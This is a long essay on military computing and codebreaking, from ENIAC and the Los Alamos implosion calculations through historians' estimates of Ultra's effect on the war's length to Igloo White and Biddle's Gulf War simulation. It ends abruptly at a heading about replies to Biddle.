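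U.S. Army Ordnance's *The ENIAC* (1961) describes the preparation of firing and bombing tables as extremely important to the army's weapons programme. The Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland did this work, with help from the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering. Both had human computers and a differential analyser. Commonly quoted times for a shell that flies for a minute give a sense of the task. The last column assumes a table with 3,000 such trajectories and leaves out the time for setting up the machines:

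| Method | One trajectory | 3,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| One person with a desk calculator | 20 hours | 60,000 hours |
| Differential analyser | 15 minutes | 750 hours |
| ENIAC | 30 seconds | 25 hours |

The work would have taken one person about thirty working years, but a hundred people could finish it in fifteen weeks, and an analyser running day and night could finish it in about a month. The army could therefore produce tables without an electronic computer, though it struggled to keep up with new guns and ammunition.

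The differential analyser was fast but had to be set up correctly. Mindell mentions that when engineers used an SCR-584 to track shells from the army's 90-mm guns, they found a significant error in the firing table. An operator had set the analyser's gears wrongly, and Sperry had already built the error into its mechanical directors. Bell could correct the M-9 because it was still in development.

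In June 1943 the army signed a contract with the Moore School for ENIAC, an electronic computer. It had about 18,000 valves, more than seven times as many as the larger version of Colossus. According to *ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer)*, a chronology on a personal website, two of its accumulators, the units that stored and added numbers, were working by July 1944, but the engineers did not finish its dividing unit until October 1945. ENIAC was not ready before Japan surrendered because the army had ordered it too late and the machine was so big and new.

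ENIAC ran its first job in December 1945, after the war had ended, so it contributed nothing to the Allied victory, although the army had paid for it because of the war. The job was a calculation for Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that had designed the atomic bomb. Physicists there wanted to know whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. The problem was far too large for ENIAC's memory, so they ran a much simplified version and learned little from it. ENIAC later became more useful to weapons designers. Haigh, Priestley and Rope's *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* describes how, in April 1948, it ran the first computerised Monte Carlo simulation, a method that estimates an average by following many randomly chosen cases.

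### Calculating an implosion

Los Alamos did its wartime calculations with people and office machines. One atomic bomb design used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium from all sides until a chain reaction could spread through it. The designers had to know how the shock wave would move inward and how much it would compress the metal.

They treated the bomb as a series of thin layers. For each layer they calculated the pressure, speed and new position a tiny fraction of a second later, then started again from the centre or the outside. The pressure depended on how the metal behaved when squeezed far harder than any laboratory could test. *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), a history of the calculations behind the first atomic test, says that doing this work by hand was not practical, especially with a realistic model of the metal's behaviour.

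The laboratory therefore ordered punched-card machines from IBM. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, calls the installation one of the most advanced of its kind. Astronomers at Columbia University had shown before the war how to use such machines for science, and the Los Alamos group had its own working by April 1944. Cards held the figures for points in the bomb, and staff carried them from machine to machine, each of which did one part of the calculation. Each full circuit advanced the simulated explosion by one small time step.

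That April the physicist Richard Feynman held a race between the machines and a team of human computers. The two sides were nearly level for two days, until the people began to tire and the machines drew ahead. The machines' endurance mattered a great deal because a real implosion problem took weeks. The race also suggests that a much larger staff working in shifts might have done the same calculations, though finding and housing them at a secret laboratory would have been difficult.

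The calculations helped produce the plutonium bomb that the United States tested in July 1945 and the one it dropped on Nagasaki in August. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another and did not need an implosion. Without the punched-card machines, the plutonium bomb would probably have come later or needed more trial explosions, but the United States would still have had an atomic bomb that August.

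### What Germany had

Germany had capable computing equipment before the war. Its anti-aircraft crews had good mechanical predictors, and IBM's German subsidiary made punched-card machines in large numbers. The V-2 carried a small electronic analogue computer that helped steer it.

Zuse's Z3 ran programs punched into film and did calculations that would have suited a ballistics laboratory, although it took about three seconds to multiply two numbers. It never went into regular use, and Allied bombs destroyed it in December 1943. A simpler relay machine that Zuse built for the Henschel aircraft company did more for the war effort. Henschel's glide bombs came out of the factory slightly misshapen, and the machine calculated how to adjust their wings and tails. Zuse's colleague Helmut Schreyer proposed an electronic computer with about 2,000 valves. Zuse later recalled that the authorities turned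 it down because they expected to win the war before it was ready.

If they had accepted, the machine would probably have made little difference. ENIAC had far more funding and still wasn't finished before the war ended. German engineers, like the Allies, could use human computers and analogue machines to calculate firing tables and rocket trajectories. Germany's atomic programme never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, so it did not reach the stage at which implosion calculations would have delayed it.

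The effects of falling behind in computing are easier to see in air defence. Estimates of how many V-1s the guns shot down by the end of August range from 1,300 to about 1,600. Time's *World Battlefronts Battle of England The Score for Robots* gives 1,500 for the guns and 1,900 for fighters. Many of the V-1s the guns hit would have got past them with only the directors and radar of 1940. Germany's own guns never had a working proximity fuze, and its gun-aiming radars used longer waves, which the Allies could jam. German gunners still shot down thousands of Allied aircraft, so their predictors were good enough to be dangerous. How many more they would have hit with the Allied equipment is unknown, but better radar and fuzes would have helped them more than a faster computer.

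## How historians have judged codebreaking since 1974

Historians have argued since 1974 about how much codebreaking shortened the war, and their estimates range from several months to four years. Unlike the number of V-1s that the guns shot down, the time saved can't be counted.

### Winterbotham's claims

Frederick Winterbotham, the air force officer who had organised the secure delivery of Ultra to commanders, wrote *The Ultra Secret* from memory. He credited Ultra with success in many campaigns. He wrote that it gave Fighter Command the number of German bombers to expect in the Battle of Britain, deprived Rommel of fuel and turned the Battle of the Atlantic in the Allies' favour. He thought Normandy was probably its greatest triumph.

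David Kahn, whose 1967 history of codebreaking had missed Ultra, reviewed Winterbotham's book in December 1974. He considered it essential to the history of the war but objected that Winterbotham wrote as though Ultra alone had won it. Winterbotham himself described battles in which good intelligence made no difference because the British had too few men or guns. Kahn also questioned Sir John Slessor, who had written the book's foreword, and Sir Norman Denning, who had been in charge of tracking U-boats at the Admiralty. Neither would say that Britain would have lost major battles without Ultra.

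Louis Tordella, a former deputy director of the NSA, was harsher in *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, a review that the CIA kept secret until 1996. He found the book full of mistakes. Winterbotham wrote of a single decoding machine, an "oracle", when the Allies had hundreds of bombes. He credited the victory at Midway to breaking Enigma, which the Japanese navy never used, and he barely mentioned the German navy's Enigma. Tordella called codebreaking a weapon of the utmost value but said that it "did not win the war". He was rather glad the book was so bad, because an accurate one would have revealed more to other countries about what American and British codebreakers could do.

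Other writers went further than Winterbotham. Campbell recalls predictions that historians would have to rewrite the history of the whole war, along with theories that blamed Allied disasters on efforts to keep the codebreaking secret. In the best-known theory, Churchill knew that the Germans were about to bomb Coventry in November 1940 and let them do it. Campbell thinks such stories may have encouraged the British government to publish an official history, which answered the Coventry story in an appendix.

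### The official history

At first hardly anyone could check these claims. When Cosgrave (1978) reviewed another book on Ultra four years after Winterbotham's, the public archives still held only a tiny part of the material. Some of the most useful records no longer existed. According to Deutsch's *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, staff had periodically destroyed weekly charts of German supplies and logs of what the Germans knew about Allied forces.

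Hinsley and his co-authors, who had access to files closed to other historians, published their first volume in 1979. The volumes trace what each source reported during the war and what commanders did about it. Noel Annan, who had worked in military intelligence in Whitehall, admired the result but complained in the London Review of Books in 1985 that it described offices and committees instead of people. He wanted to know how far each service had slanted intelligence to suit itself. Hinsley told readers who found the volumes dry that "it was meant to be bloodless", according to the British Academy.

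By 1988, according to Campbell, historians widely agreed that Ultra had been decisive at three stages of the war against Germany: in keeping Rommel out of Egypt in the summer of 1942, in the Atlantic after December 1942, and in the deception that protected the Normandy landings. But Campbell thought the huge difference in economic and military strength had decided the outcome of the war, and that Ultra had shortened it by many months, arguably by a year or more.

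In the deception, German spies whom the British had captured and turned reported that a large army, which did not exist, was waiting in south-east England to cross the Channel at its narrowest point. Ultra showed whether the Germans believed the reports. Deutsch argues that this all but dictated the choice of Normandy. After a landing there, the Germans could still expect a bigger one near Calais, so they would keep strong forces there. If the Allies had landed near Calais first, the Germans would not have believed that a second landing was coming in Normandy and would have sent everything they had against the first. The argument is persuasive, though Deutsch admits that the records then open did not show Allied planners reasoning this way.

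### Hinsley's chain of events

The official history established what Ultra had contributed at the time. To work out how much it shortened the war, Hinsley had to imagine the war without it, which he did in his 1992 lecture and again in a talk at Cambridge in October 1993. His argument runs as follows:

1. **Egypt.** Rommel exploits his victory at Gazala and takes Egypt in the summer of 1942. Malta then falls too.
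2. **The Mediterranean.** The Allies don't finish conquering North Africa until the summer of 1944 at the earliest, instead of May 1943. That is too late for a landing in France the same year.
3. **The U-boats.** Alternatively, the Allies abandon the Mediterranean and prepare to cross the Channel directly. But without Ultra they have not controlled the U-boats in 1941 or crippled them in 1943, so they can't build up their forces in Britain in time for 1944.
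4. **Normandy.** By 1945 Germany has finished its coastal defences and has more armoured divisions to meet an invasion. It is bombarding Britain with V-weapons and bringing new U-boats and jet aircraft into service. The Allies wait until 1946.
5. **The advance into Germany.** Against these stronger defences, the Allies need longer than the eleven months they took in 1944–45.

The second and third steps are alternatives, so their delays cannot be added together. Postponing the landings from 1944 to 1946 accounts for two years of delay, and a slower advance accounts for any further delay.

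Hinsley gave inconsistent estimates of how much Ultra shortened the war. In a 1993 talk he said "not less" than two years and probably four, but he ended the same talk with two years, perhaps three and possibly four. According to the British Academy's memoir, he thought it was certainly one year and might have been two. The four-year figure deserves the least weight, because it comes from an informal talk. According to a letter to the journal *Cryptologia*, which appears in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, Hinsley gave the talk without knowing that anyone would publish it. The letter also corrects several slips.

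Hinsley consistently said that the Allies would have won without codebreaking, though he said in 1993 that the war would have been longer and much more brutal. The BBC has reported that, according to an official history, the outcome would have been uncertain without Bletchley, but Hinsley did not say this in either talk.

### Would the landings have waited until 1946?

Ultra very likely helped to keep Rommel out of Egypt, though probably not by itself. Hinsley's estimate that losing Egypt would have caused a year's delay is harder to assess because he does not say how he arrived at it. The estimate also applies only if the Allies had carried on in the Mediterranean. American planners had always preferred to cross the Channel as early as possible, and losing Egypt might have led the Allies to adopt that plan. Any delay would then have depended entirely on the U-boats.

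The main objection to calling codebreaking decisive is that the United States was building merchant ships, escorts and aircraft on a scale that Germany could not match. Keegan thinks the Allies could have won in the Atlantic without codebreakers, and Erskine thinks they would have won, though not before the second half of 1943. Hinsley accepts that they would have won eventually, but says victory would have come too late for a landing in 1944. He also accepts that they could have shortened the delay by taking resources from the Pacific.

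Even if codebreaking saved only a few months in the Atlantic, losing those months could plausibly have delayed the invasion across the Channel by a year. The crossing needed reasonable weather, so if the Allies had missed the summer of 1944, they would probably have had to wait until the following spring. A one-year delay also fits Hinsley's remark, which the British Academy quotes, that the U-boats "would not have done us in" but would have "put another year on the war".

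The second year is much more doubtful. To argue for a further delay from 1945 to 1946, Hinsley describes how German defences would have improved but not how Allied forces would have grown in the same period. He does say that the Western Allies would not have been idle, and asks who can tell what other strategies they would have tried. That uncertainty seems to undermine his confidence that they would have waited until 1946.

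#### The Soviet advance

Hinsley's dates also refer to the landings in France, and the war might have ended without those landings. In the summer of 1944 the Soviet army encircled the German forces in Belorussia, and the following April it reached Berlin. Without a front in France or Italy, Germany could have sent more troops east, but it could not have withdrawn all its troops from the west while the Allies were preparing to invade.

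Losing Ultra would probably have done little direct harm to the Soviets. Britain sent Moscow summaries of what Ultra showed about the eastern front, pretending they came from high-ranking German officers via Switzerland. Britain sometimes stopped sending them when relations were bad. A Soviet agent at Bletchley also supplied actual decrypts around the time of the battle of Kursk. But Hinsley points out that the Soviets also had good air reconnaissance and an enormous network of spies behind the German lines.

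In 1992 Hinsley asked whether the Soviets would have defeated Germany, lost to it or fought it to a stalemate while the Western Allies waited, and said that not even counterfactual historians could answer. This leaves a large gap in his estimate of how much Ultra shortened the war. If the Soviets would have won alone in late 1945 or 1946, Ultra shortened the war by perhaps a year, and its greatest effect might have been on how much of Europe the Soviet army occupied.

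#### The atomic bomb

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. If Germany had still been fighting, the bomb might have ended the European war that autumn, only a few months after it actually ended. When an audience member raised this in 1993, Hinsley answered that proper counterfactual history could not really take the bomb into account. He conceded that the prospects of the Allies dropping it on Germany would have been "quite high", and that doing so would have been easier to justify than using it on Japan.

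His reason for leaving out the bomb isn't convincing. He includes the jets, rockets and new U-boats that Germany would have had in 1945, so he should also include the bomb, which worked by that summer and which he assumed the Allies would still have had. A better argument would be that the Americans had only a few bombs in 1945 and that Hitler might not have surrendered after one or two. Even so, the bomb makes a delay of three or four years look very unlikely.

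#### What else would have changed

Without Ultra, the Allies would still have had air photographs, prisoners, agents and field radio intelligence. They doubled the length of the Normandy front on the basis of such sources. The *Cryptologia* letter shows that Hinsley sometimes gave Ultra too much credit. He told his Cambridge audience that reading the German secret service's Enigma had let Britain capture every arriving spy, but Germany was sending spies from September 1940 and Bletchley did not read that Enigma until 25 December 1941.

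A 1984 Spectator review of the official history pointed out that much of what agents reported from enemy territory had already reached London through Ultra. This made the agents less important to the war as it happened, but it also means that without Ultra, London would still have received some of the same information, only later and with less reason to trust it.

Dermot Turing, a historian and the nephew of Alan Turing, thinks losing Ultra would have hurt the Allies more than Hinsley's account suggests. In History of War's *What if the Allies Hadn’t Cracked the Enigma Code?*, he argues that the British were embarrassingly slow to accept that the Germans were reading their codes, and accepted it only because decrypted Enigma messages proved it. Without that proof, Germany might have kept its advantage and extended it to other theatres. He is right that Allied ciphers would also have been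 less secure without Ultra. For convoys, though, the danger would probably have been limited, since the Allies introduced a secure cipher machine in the North Atlantic in November 1943.

Some of these considerations suggest a larger effect and others a smaller one, and no calculation can combine them. The best-supported estimate is probably that codebreaking shortened the war by about a year, with a wide margin either way. This estimate rests mainly on the risk that, without codebreaking, the Allies could not have invaded France in the summer of 1944.

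### Fourteen million lives

The claim that codebreaking saved at least 14 million lives comes from Jack Copeland, a philosopher who has written widely about Alan Turing. Copeland (2012), in *Alan Turing, Code-Breaker*, assumed that the war would have lasted two to three years longer if Turing's group had not broken the U-boats' Enigma. He then multiplied by the average number of deaths in each year of fighting in Europe:

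7 million deaths a year × 2 to 3 years = 14 to 21 million.

The BBC's *Alan Turing*, part of a series for the centenary of Turing's birth, carried the same calculation under a headline about "millions of lives". Copeland admits that the war might still have ended in 1945 for another reason, such as a nuclear attack on Berlin, but says the numbers show how large Turing's contribution was.

They convey it only if the assumption about time is right. The method gives 7 million deaths for one extra year of war, but about 2.3 million if an atomic bomb had ended the war four months late. The death rate is also uncertain. Most deaths in Europe occurred in the fighting between Germany and the Soviet Union or in the lands Germany occupied in the east. The number of further deaths would therefore have depended largely on how the Soviet campaign went, which Hinsley said he could not reconstruct.

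Other organisations give different versions. Bill Tutte Memorial's *Bletchley Park* puts the saving at up to two years and 20 million lives, which implies 10 million deaths a year. Bletchley Park's own exhibit on Google Arts & Culture also says up to two years but claims only "countless lives". The main estimates are:

| Source | Time saved | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell, 1988 | Many months, arguably a year or more | Hundreds of thousands |
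| Hinsley, 1993 | Two to four years | No figure |
| British Academy, reporting Hinsley's view | One year, perhaps two | No figure |
| Copeland, 2012 | Two to three years | 14 to 21 million |
| Bill Tutte Memorial | Up to two years | 20 million |
| Google Arts & Culture | Up to two years | "Countless" |

Campbell and Copeland disagree far more about how many lives codebreaking saved than about how much it shortened the war. Campbell does not explain how he reached his figure of hundreds of thousands, but it would be a very low toll for another year of war across Europe.

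There are also fewer independent estimates than the table suggests. Copeland relies on Hinsley for the effect of a delayed invasion, and Dermot Turing says he would not argue with Hinsley's estimate of two years. In History Revealed's *Your guide to Bletchley Park, the key WW2 decryption centre*, the historian Roger Moorhouse says that Eisenhower also credited Bletchley with two years. Eisenhower's letter to Menzies in July 1945 doesn't support this, because it gives no number of years. He wrote that the intelligence had saved thousands of British and American lives and helped to speed the German surrender.

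People have also credited the same two years to different individuals. Copeland treats them as a measure of Turing's work on the U-boats. According to the University of Waterloo, Jerry Roberts, who worked on Tunny, said that Bill Tutte had shortened the war by about two years. Both could be partly right if the Allies needed both men's work, but the two estimates can't be added to make four years. Both also credit one man with the work of thousands, as does the story that Flowers built Colossus alone.

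### The sceptics

Antony Beevor, reviewing Max Hastings's *The Secret War* in The New York Review of Books, calls claims about the months or years that Ultra saved "specious", because the results of most secret work are almost impossible to quantify. He thinks nobody can tell whether Ultra saved Britain from collapse in the Atlantic. But he thinks Montgomery, who boasted about his victory in North Africa, owed a great deal of it to Ultra.

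John Ferris made a similar argument in 2020 in *Behind the Enigma*, his authorised history of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He told the BBC that many Britons wrongly believe Bletchley won the war. He called its work "amazing" and agreed that it hastened victory, but not necessarily by as much as some people have claimed. Hinsley would have accepted Ferris's statement that intelligence never wins a war on its own, and the two historians disagree much less about Bletchley than the headlines suggest.

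Ferris is more critical of what he calls the "cult of Bletchley". In a passage in The National's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to Britain’s Second World War effort ‘overstated’*, he describes how enthusiasts turned dilapidated buildings into a place of pilgrimage. He argues that the legend protected GCHQ when its future was in doubt. The agency so had little reason to correct it, although it gave Ferris extensive access to its secret files and let him reach his own conclusions. In a review for a CIA journal, the NSA historian Jessica Garrett-Harsch quotes his view that Bletchley "matters too much for the history to be understood through myth".

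He does not think signals intelligence is always secondary. He told the BBC that Britain probably could not have won the Falklands War of 1982 without GCHQ, which let British commanders know within hours what orders the Argentine forces had received. This is consistent with his view of Bletchley, because the Allies had far more resources to spare from 1942 than Britain had in the Falklands. There, a small British force was fighting a close campaign 8,000 miles from home, and losing one advantage could have changed the result.

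The popular claim that codebreaking won the war is still in circulation. In August 2025 a British publisher reissued Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* with the subtitle *Guarding the Secrets that Won the Second World War*.

### One turning point or a gradual effect?

Historians who agree that codebreaking shortened the war disagree about when it did so. Moorhouse points to the breaking of the naval codes in 1941–42. He argues that without it, Britain might have starved or become militarily helpless long before D-Day, and Ultra's later successes would hardly have mattered. The best evidence for his view is that Britain was weak at the time, with few escorts and no American ally until December 1941. The evidence against it is that the Allies survived ten months in 1942 when they could not read the U-boats' messages, although it helped that most of the U-boats spent much of that time off the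 American coast.

Midway is the clearest case of codebreaking making a difference at a single moment, because the codebreakers uncovered the Japanese plan in time for the battle. Hastings, whom Beevor quotes, considers Rochefort's work "arguably the most influential single intelligence achievement of the global conflict". But Midway had little effect on the war against Germany, and even in the Pacific it probably hastened a shift in power that American shipyards would have produced anyway.

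The case for treating December 1942 as decisive is that Bletchley broke back into Shark, the U-boat cipher, just before the critical months in the Atlantic. Shipping losses fell markedly over the winter. But in March 1943, although Bletchley was reading Shark for most of that month, losses rose close to the level that Hinsley thinks would have cut Britain's supply line if it had lasted.

Dermot Turing places the war's turning point in the middle of 1943. By then the Allies could follow the U-boats reliably, and in June they changed the convoy cipher that the Germans had been reading. He doubts that the war would have turned without that change. The dates weaken his argument, because Dönitz had already withdrawn his U-boats from the convoy routes in May, and the fighting in North Africa had ended the same month.

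Some evidence supports each of these dates, but none marks a point after which the Allies could rely on Ultra. Bletchley lost the German army's keys in Africa in December 1941, and lost its view of the German army again for the first two days in Normandy. But it got better at recovering. After the long loss of Shark in 1942, it needed only nine days to break the cipher again the following March, using what the codebreakers had learned from reading the traffic. Over the same years Bletchley's staff grew from about 120 to 7,000, and its monthly output of Enigma and Tunny decrypts rose from 30,000 to 90,000.

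Deutsch makes the best argument for a gradual effect. He imagines a commander who always receives his Ultra several months late. The commander gets no warning of tomorrow's attack, but he still learns how the enemy organises his forces, which generals exaggerate and how long a battered division takes to recover. Deutsch suspects that this knowledge may have been Ultra's most valuable contribution. Hinsley's account of Tunny supports him. Bletchley usually read Tunny messages five to seven days late, but they were still useful because they dealt with long-term plans and assessments.

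Deutsch quotes the German historian Jürgen Rohwer, who asked why the war lasted so long if the Allies knew everything in advance. Deutsch replies that Ultra could only wear down the enemy's strength bit by bit. Annan adds that knowing the enemy was in trouble did not make him collapse. Decrypts often showed German units desperately short of men and fuel, but these units went on fighting with more skill than the Allied troops facing them. Churchill read the same messages and could not understand why his generals were so slow to attack.

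This reading has its own weakness, because historians can compare a battle plan with the decrypt that revealed it but have no similar test for a general's improving judgement. The destroyed logs would have been some of the best evidence. Even so, this reading explains more of the record than any single date does. A sudden effect is easiest to demonstrate at Matapan and Midway, where a fleet needed to be in the right place on a particular day.

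## Computing leads in Vietnam and the Gulf War, 1967–1991

The United States had a far larger computing lead in Vietnam than any country had in the Second World War. Germany and Japan had codebreakers and gun-aiming computers, but North Vietnam had nothing like the American mainframes. The United States kept its lead throughout the war and still lost. In 1991 the United States also had a large lead over Iraq and won in six weeks, so the size of the lead can't by itself explain both results.

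### Listening to the Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths mostly in Laos. Laos was officially neutral, so the United States could not send large numbers of troops to block the trail. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, began to rethink the bombing of North Vietnam within six months of its start in 1965 and took up a Harvard law professor's idea for a barrier. John Correll's history *Igloo White*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes McNamara's plan for fences, sensors and troops in the east, and mines and sensor-guided bombing in Laos. He estimated the cost at about $1 billion. The military never built the ground barrier as planned, but the operation in Laos, called Igloo White, began in late 1967.

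The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* and other official accounts describe these steps:

1. **Sensors.** Aircraft dropped small radio transmitters along the trail, some with microphones and others that detected vibrations in the ground. Correll puts the total at 20,000.
2. **Relay.** An aircraft circling overhead picked up the signals and passed them to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand.
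3. **Computers.** Two IBM 360/65 mainframes processed the signals, and analysts decided which ones came from trucks. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Construction of the Infiltration Surveillance Center Begins* adds that the centre also used the data to predict the times and routes of future convoys.
4. **Strikes.** The centre passed targets to commanders, who sent aircraft to attack them.

Suppose a truck sets off two sensors one kilometre apart, with four minutes between the signals. It is moving at 15 kilometres an hour and should be five kilometres farther along the road in another 20 minutes. A wartime gun director made the same kind of prediction, but only a few seconds ahead. In 20 minutes the driver could stop, turn off the road or hide.

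### Twenty thousand trucks

In the dry season of 1970–71, the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged more than 20,000 trucks, which by some accounts was more than North Vietnam had. Sceptics joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" ate the wrecks at night, because reconnaissance aircraft often found few of them the next morning.

There were good reasons to doubt the crews' counts of destroyed trucks. Crews usually attacked in the dark, when they could easily mistake a fire or an explosion for a destroyed truck, and the North Vietnamese could repair some of the damaged trucks. Quiet sensors didn't prove that the bombs had destroyed the trucks, because the drivers might have switched off their engines or the bombs might have destroyed the sensors. Intelligence analysts discounted the claims heavily, but nobody knows the true number.

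The North Vietnamese also adapted in ways that did not require them to catch up in computing. They built alternative roads, camouflaged them, repaired craters quickly and placed anti-aircraft guns along the route. They reportedly played recordings of truck engines to mislead the sensors. The Soviet Union and China supplied replacement trucks.

Even by the Air Force's own estimates, thousands of tons of supplies reached South Vietnam in a dry season. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam launched a major offensive with tanks and heavy artillery. Some of the tanks had come down the trail to An Loc, about 60 miles north of Saigon. Igloo White probably made the trail harder to use but did not close it, so it was not decisive even in the campaign against North Vietnam's supplies.

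Later writers put the running cost at about $1 billion a year. Even if every claim was true, that comes to $50,000 for each of the 20,000 trucks, several times what a truck cost.

The same sensors seem to have worked better at Khe Sanh, a US Marine base that the North Vietnamese besieged early in 1968. The Marines used them to aim artillery at troops gathering nearby. The attackers had to come close to the base, and the guns could fire within minutes, so the sensors' reports were less likely to be out of date.

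### What computers did in the Gulf

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The following January a US-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces, and on 24 February it attacked on the ground. By then computers had become small enough to fit inside bombs, missiles and hand-held receivers.

GPS, a network of satellites that broadcast time signals, greatly improved navigation. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite by timing the signal, which travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second. It needs signals from four satellites to find its position in three dimensions and correct the error in its own clock. The network was still incomplete in 1991, but it helped Coalition units cross a desert with few landmarks.

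Laser-guided bombs had a detector that found the spot where an aircraft was pointing a laser, and a small computer that moved the fins to steer the bomb towards it. They could therefore correct errors as they fell, whereas a bomb aimed with the Norden bombsight could not be steered after release. Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated by comparing the ground below them with stored maps. But fewer than one in ten of the bombs that Coalition aircraft dropped in the Gulf War were guided.

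On the ground, a computer in the American M1A1 tank adjusted the gun's aim for distance, wind and the target's movement. The tank also had thermal sights, which show differences in heat and work in darkness. Defense Media Network's *Gulf War Some Lessons Learned From the Land War* reports that crews of the Bradley, a lighter armoured vehicle, found their infrared sights very effective even in sandstorms.

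Planners also used computers to prepare a daily order, often hundreds of pages long, that gave each aircraft its target, timing and refuelling point. This let them coordinate thousands of flights, but each order took about two days to prepare. The navy's carriers could not receive it electronically, so aircraft had to deliver copies to them.

### Testing the claims for air power

The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) was a semi-official history by a team under the historian Eliot Cohen. Its figures on Iraqi losses became central to the later debate through *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), by Stephen Biddle, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Biddle reports that before the ground attack Iraq had lost about 48 per cent of its tanks in the area, 30 per cent of its armoured troop carriers and nearly 60 per cent of its artillery. But the Republican Guard, its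 best force, had lost less than 24 per cent of its tanks.

The Survey concluded that the equipment losses were "not decisive in any direct way", because Iraq did not run out of tanks or guns. Bombing may have done more to destroy morale. Iraqi conscripts at the border surrendered in large numbers, although Biddle points out that they may never have wanted to fight.

The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, gave a harsher assessment. Its report *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* (1997) put the bomb hit rate of the F-117 stealth aircraft at 41 to 60 per cent, compared with the 80 per cent the military had claimed. Destroying a target took an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones, far more than one bomb per target.

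A hit rate of around 50 per cent is still impressive, since four bombs would all miss only one time in 16. American bombers in the Second World War had been far less accurate. The average tonnage also doesn't show how much was needed, because commanders sometimes sent more aircraft to targets that were already destroyed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air War* notes that pilots could not always tell whether a target was a tank or a truck, or whether it was already destroyed. Clouds, smoke and even humidity made their sensors less effective.

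*GAO Launches a Dud*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is sympathetic to the Air Force, attacked an earlier summary of the evaluation for suggesting that stealth aircraft and guided bombs were no better than older, cheaper systems. The criticism has some merit, because a cheap aircraft may do well only after better ones have destroyed the air defences. But the GAO figures show that the postwar claims for the new weapons were exaggerated.

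### Biddle's argument

Biddle wanted to explain why so few Coalition troops died. The Coalition had 795,000 troops and lost 240 of them, fewer than one in 3,000. That loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, which was also a one-sided victory. Most published predictions of Coalition deaths had been more than ten times too high.

He finds problems with each of the usual explanations:

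- **Bombing.** At least 600 Iraqi tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles survived and fought back. Germany had fewer than 500 tanks in Normandy in July 1944.
- **Better tanks.** The US Marines mostly used tanks from the 1960s without thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the US Army. At the army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s usually lost to a highly skilled opposing force that simulated Soviet-made tanks.
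- **Numbers.** At Medina Ridge, an American brigade destroyed an Iraqi brigade of about the same size, in prepared positions, without any American casualties.
- **Poor Iraqi skill.** Other armies had fought about as badly without losing so cheaply for the attacker. Biddle's examples include the Italians in North Africa in 1941 and Argentine conscripts in the Falklands.

The training comparison is the weakest of these points, because the opposing force fights on the same ground all year and its soldiers don't risk death. The Marines are better evidence, though Coalition aircraft protected them too.

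Biddle argues that technology and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effects. The Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles did not stop modern shells, and they showed the Americans where to shoot. Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn the main force of an attack, although a one-word radio message would have been enough.

Air power made the second mistake much worse. During weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to leave their vehicles and take shelter, so when American tanks opened fire, many assumed it was another air attack and stayed in their shelters. The bombing helped the ground forces even where it had destroyed few tanks.

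### Refighting the battle of 73 Easting

On 26 February, during a sandstorm, part of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment met a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. Their shots hit 182 times out of 215, or 85 per cent.

Researchers then reconstructed the battle from documents, surveys of the ground and interviews with the participants. This let Biddle use Janus, an army combat simulation, to change one factor at a time. There were 68 American vehicles in the battle. The simulated losses were:

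| Scenario | Iraqi mistakes | American force | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | No warning, poor positions | As in the battle | 2 |
| A | Neither | As in the battle | Almost 50 |
| B | No warning | As in the battle | 5 |
| C | Poor positions | As in the battle | About 2 |
| D | Poor positions | No thermal sights | 39 |
| E | No warning, poor positions | No thermal sights | 16 |
| F | No warning, poor positions | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
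| G | No warning, poor positions | Strung-out formation | More than 25 |

In the simulation, correcting the Iraqi positions alone added three vehicles to American losses, and giving the Iraqis warning alone added almost none. Correcting both mistakes raised American losses from two to almost 50, compared with about five if the two effects had simply added up, and reduced Iraqi losses from 86 to about 30.

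In scenario A, the Iraqi tanks hide completely below ground while each commander watches from his hatch. A tank moves up to fire only when its crew sees a target. The American crews can see much farther through the blowing sand with their thermal sights, but the Iraqi tanks stay hidden until the two sides are close together. By then, the Iraqi crews have had enough warning to get inside their tanks.

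When the Iraqis had warning but poor positions, removing the Americans' thermal sights raised American losses from about two to 39. When they had neither warning nor good positions, losses without the sights were only 16, because many Iraqi crews were out of their vehicles. Taking away American air supremacy as well raised losses to 40, since the crews no longer had a reason to leave their vehicles.

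Scenario G shows that the Americans' own skill also mattered. When their units arrived in small groups instead of together, they lost more than ten times as many vehicles, even though they had the same equipment and the Iraqis made the same mistakes.

The simulation has important limits. Janus gives every crew American-level skill unless the user adds mistakes, so scenario A represents something close to an American force using Iraqi equipment. Iraq would have needed far more than deeper holes and better lookouts to fight that well. The army's own simulations, which assumed that Iraqi tanks always kept their turrets above ground, found a much smaller effect from improving the positions, so the most striking result depends on tanks being able to hide completely. The simulation also covers only one battle in a flat desert, though Biddle's wider argument draws on other fighting.

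### The replies

Three replies appeared in 1997. Biddle answered them at length in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), which sets out his critics' arguments as he understood them.

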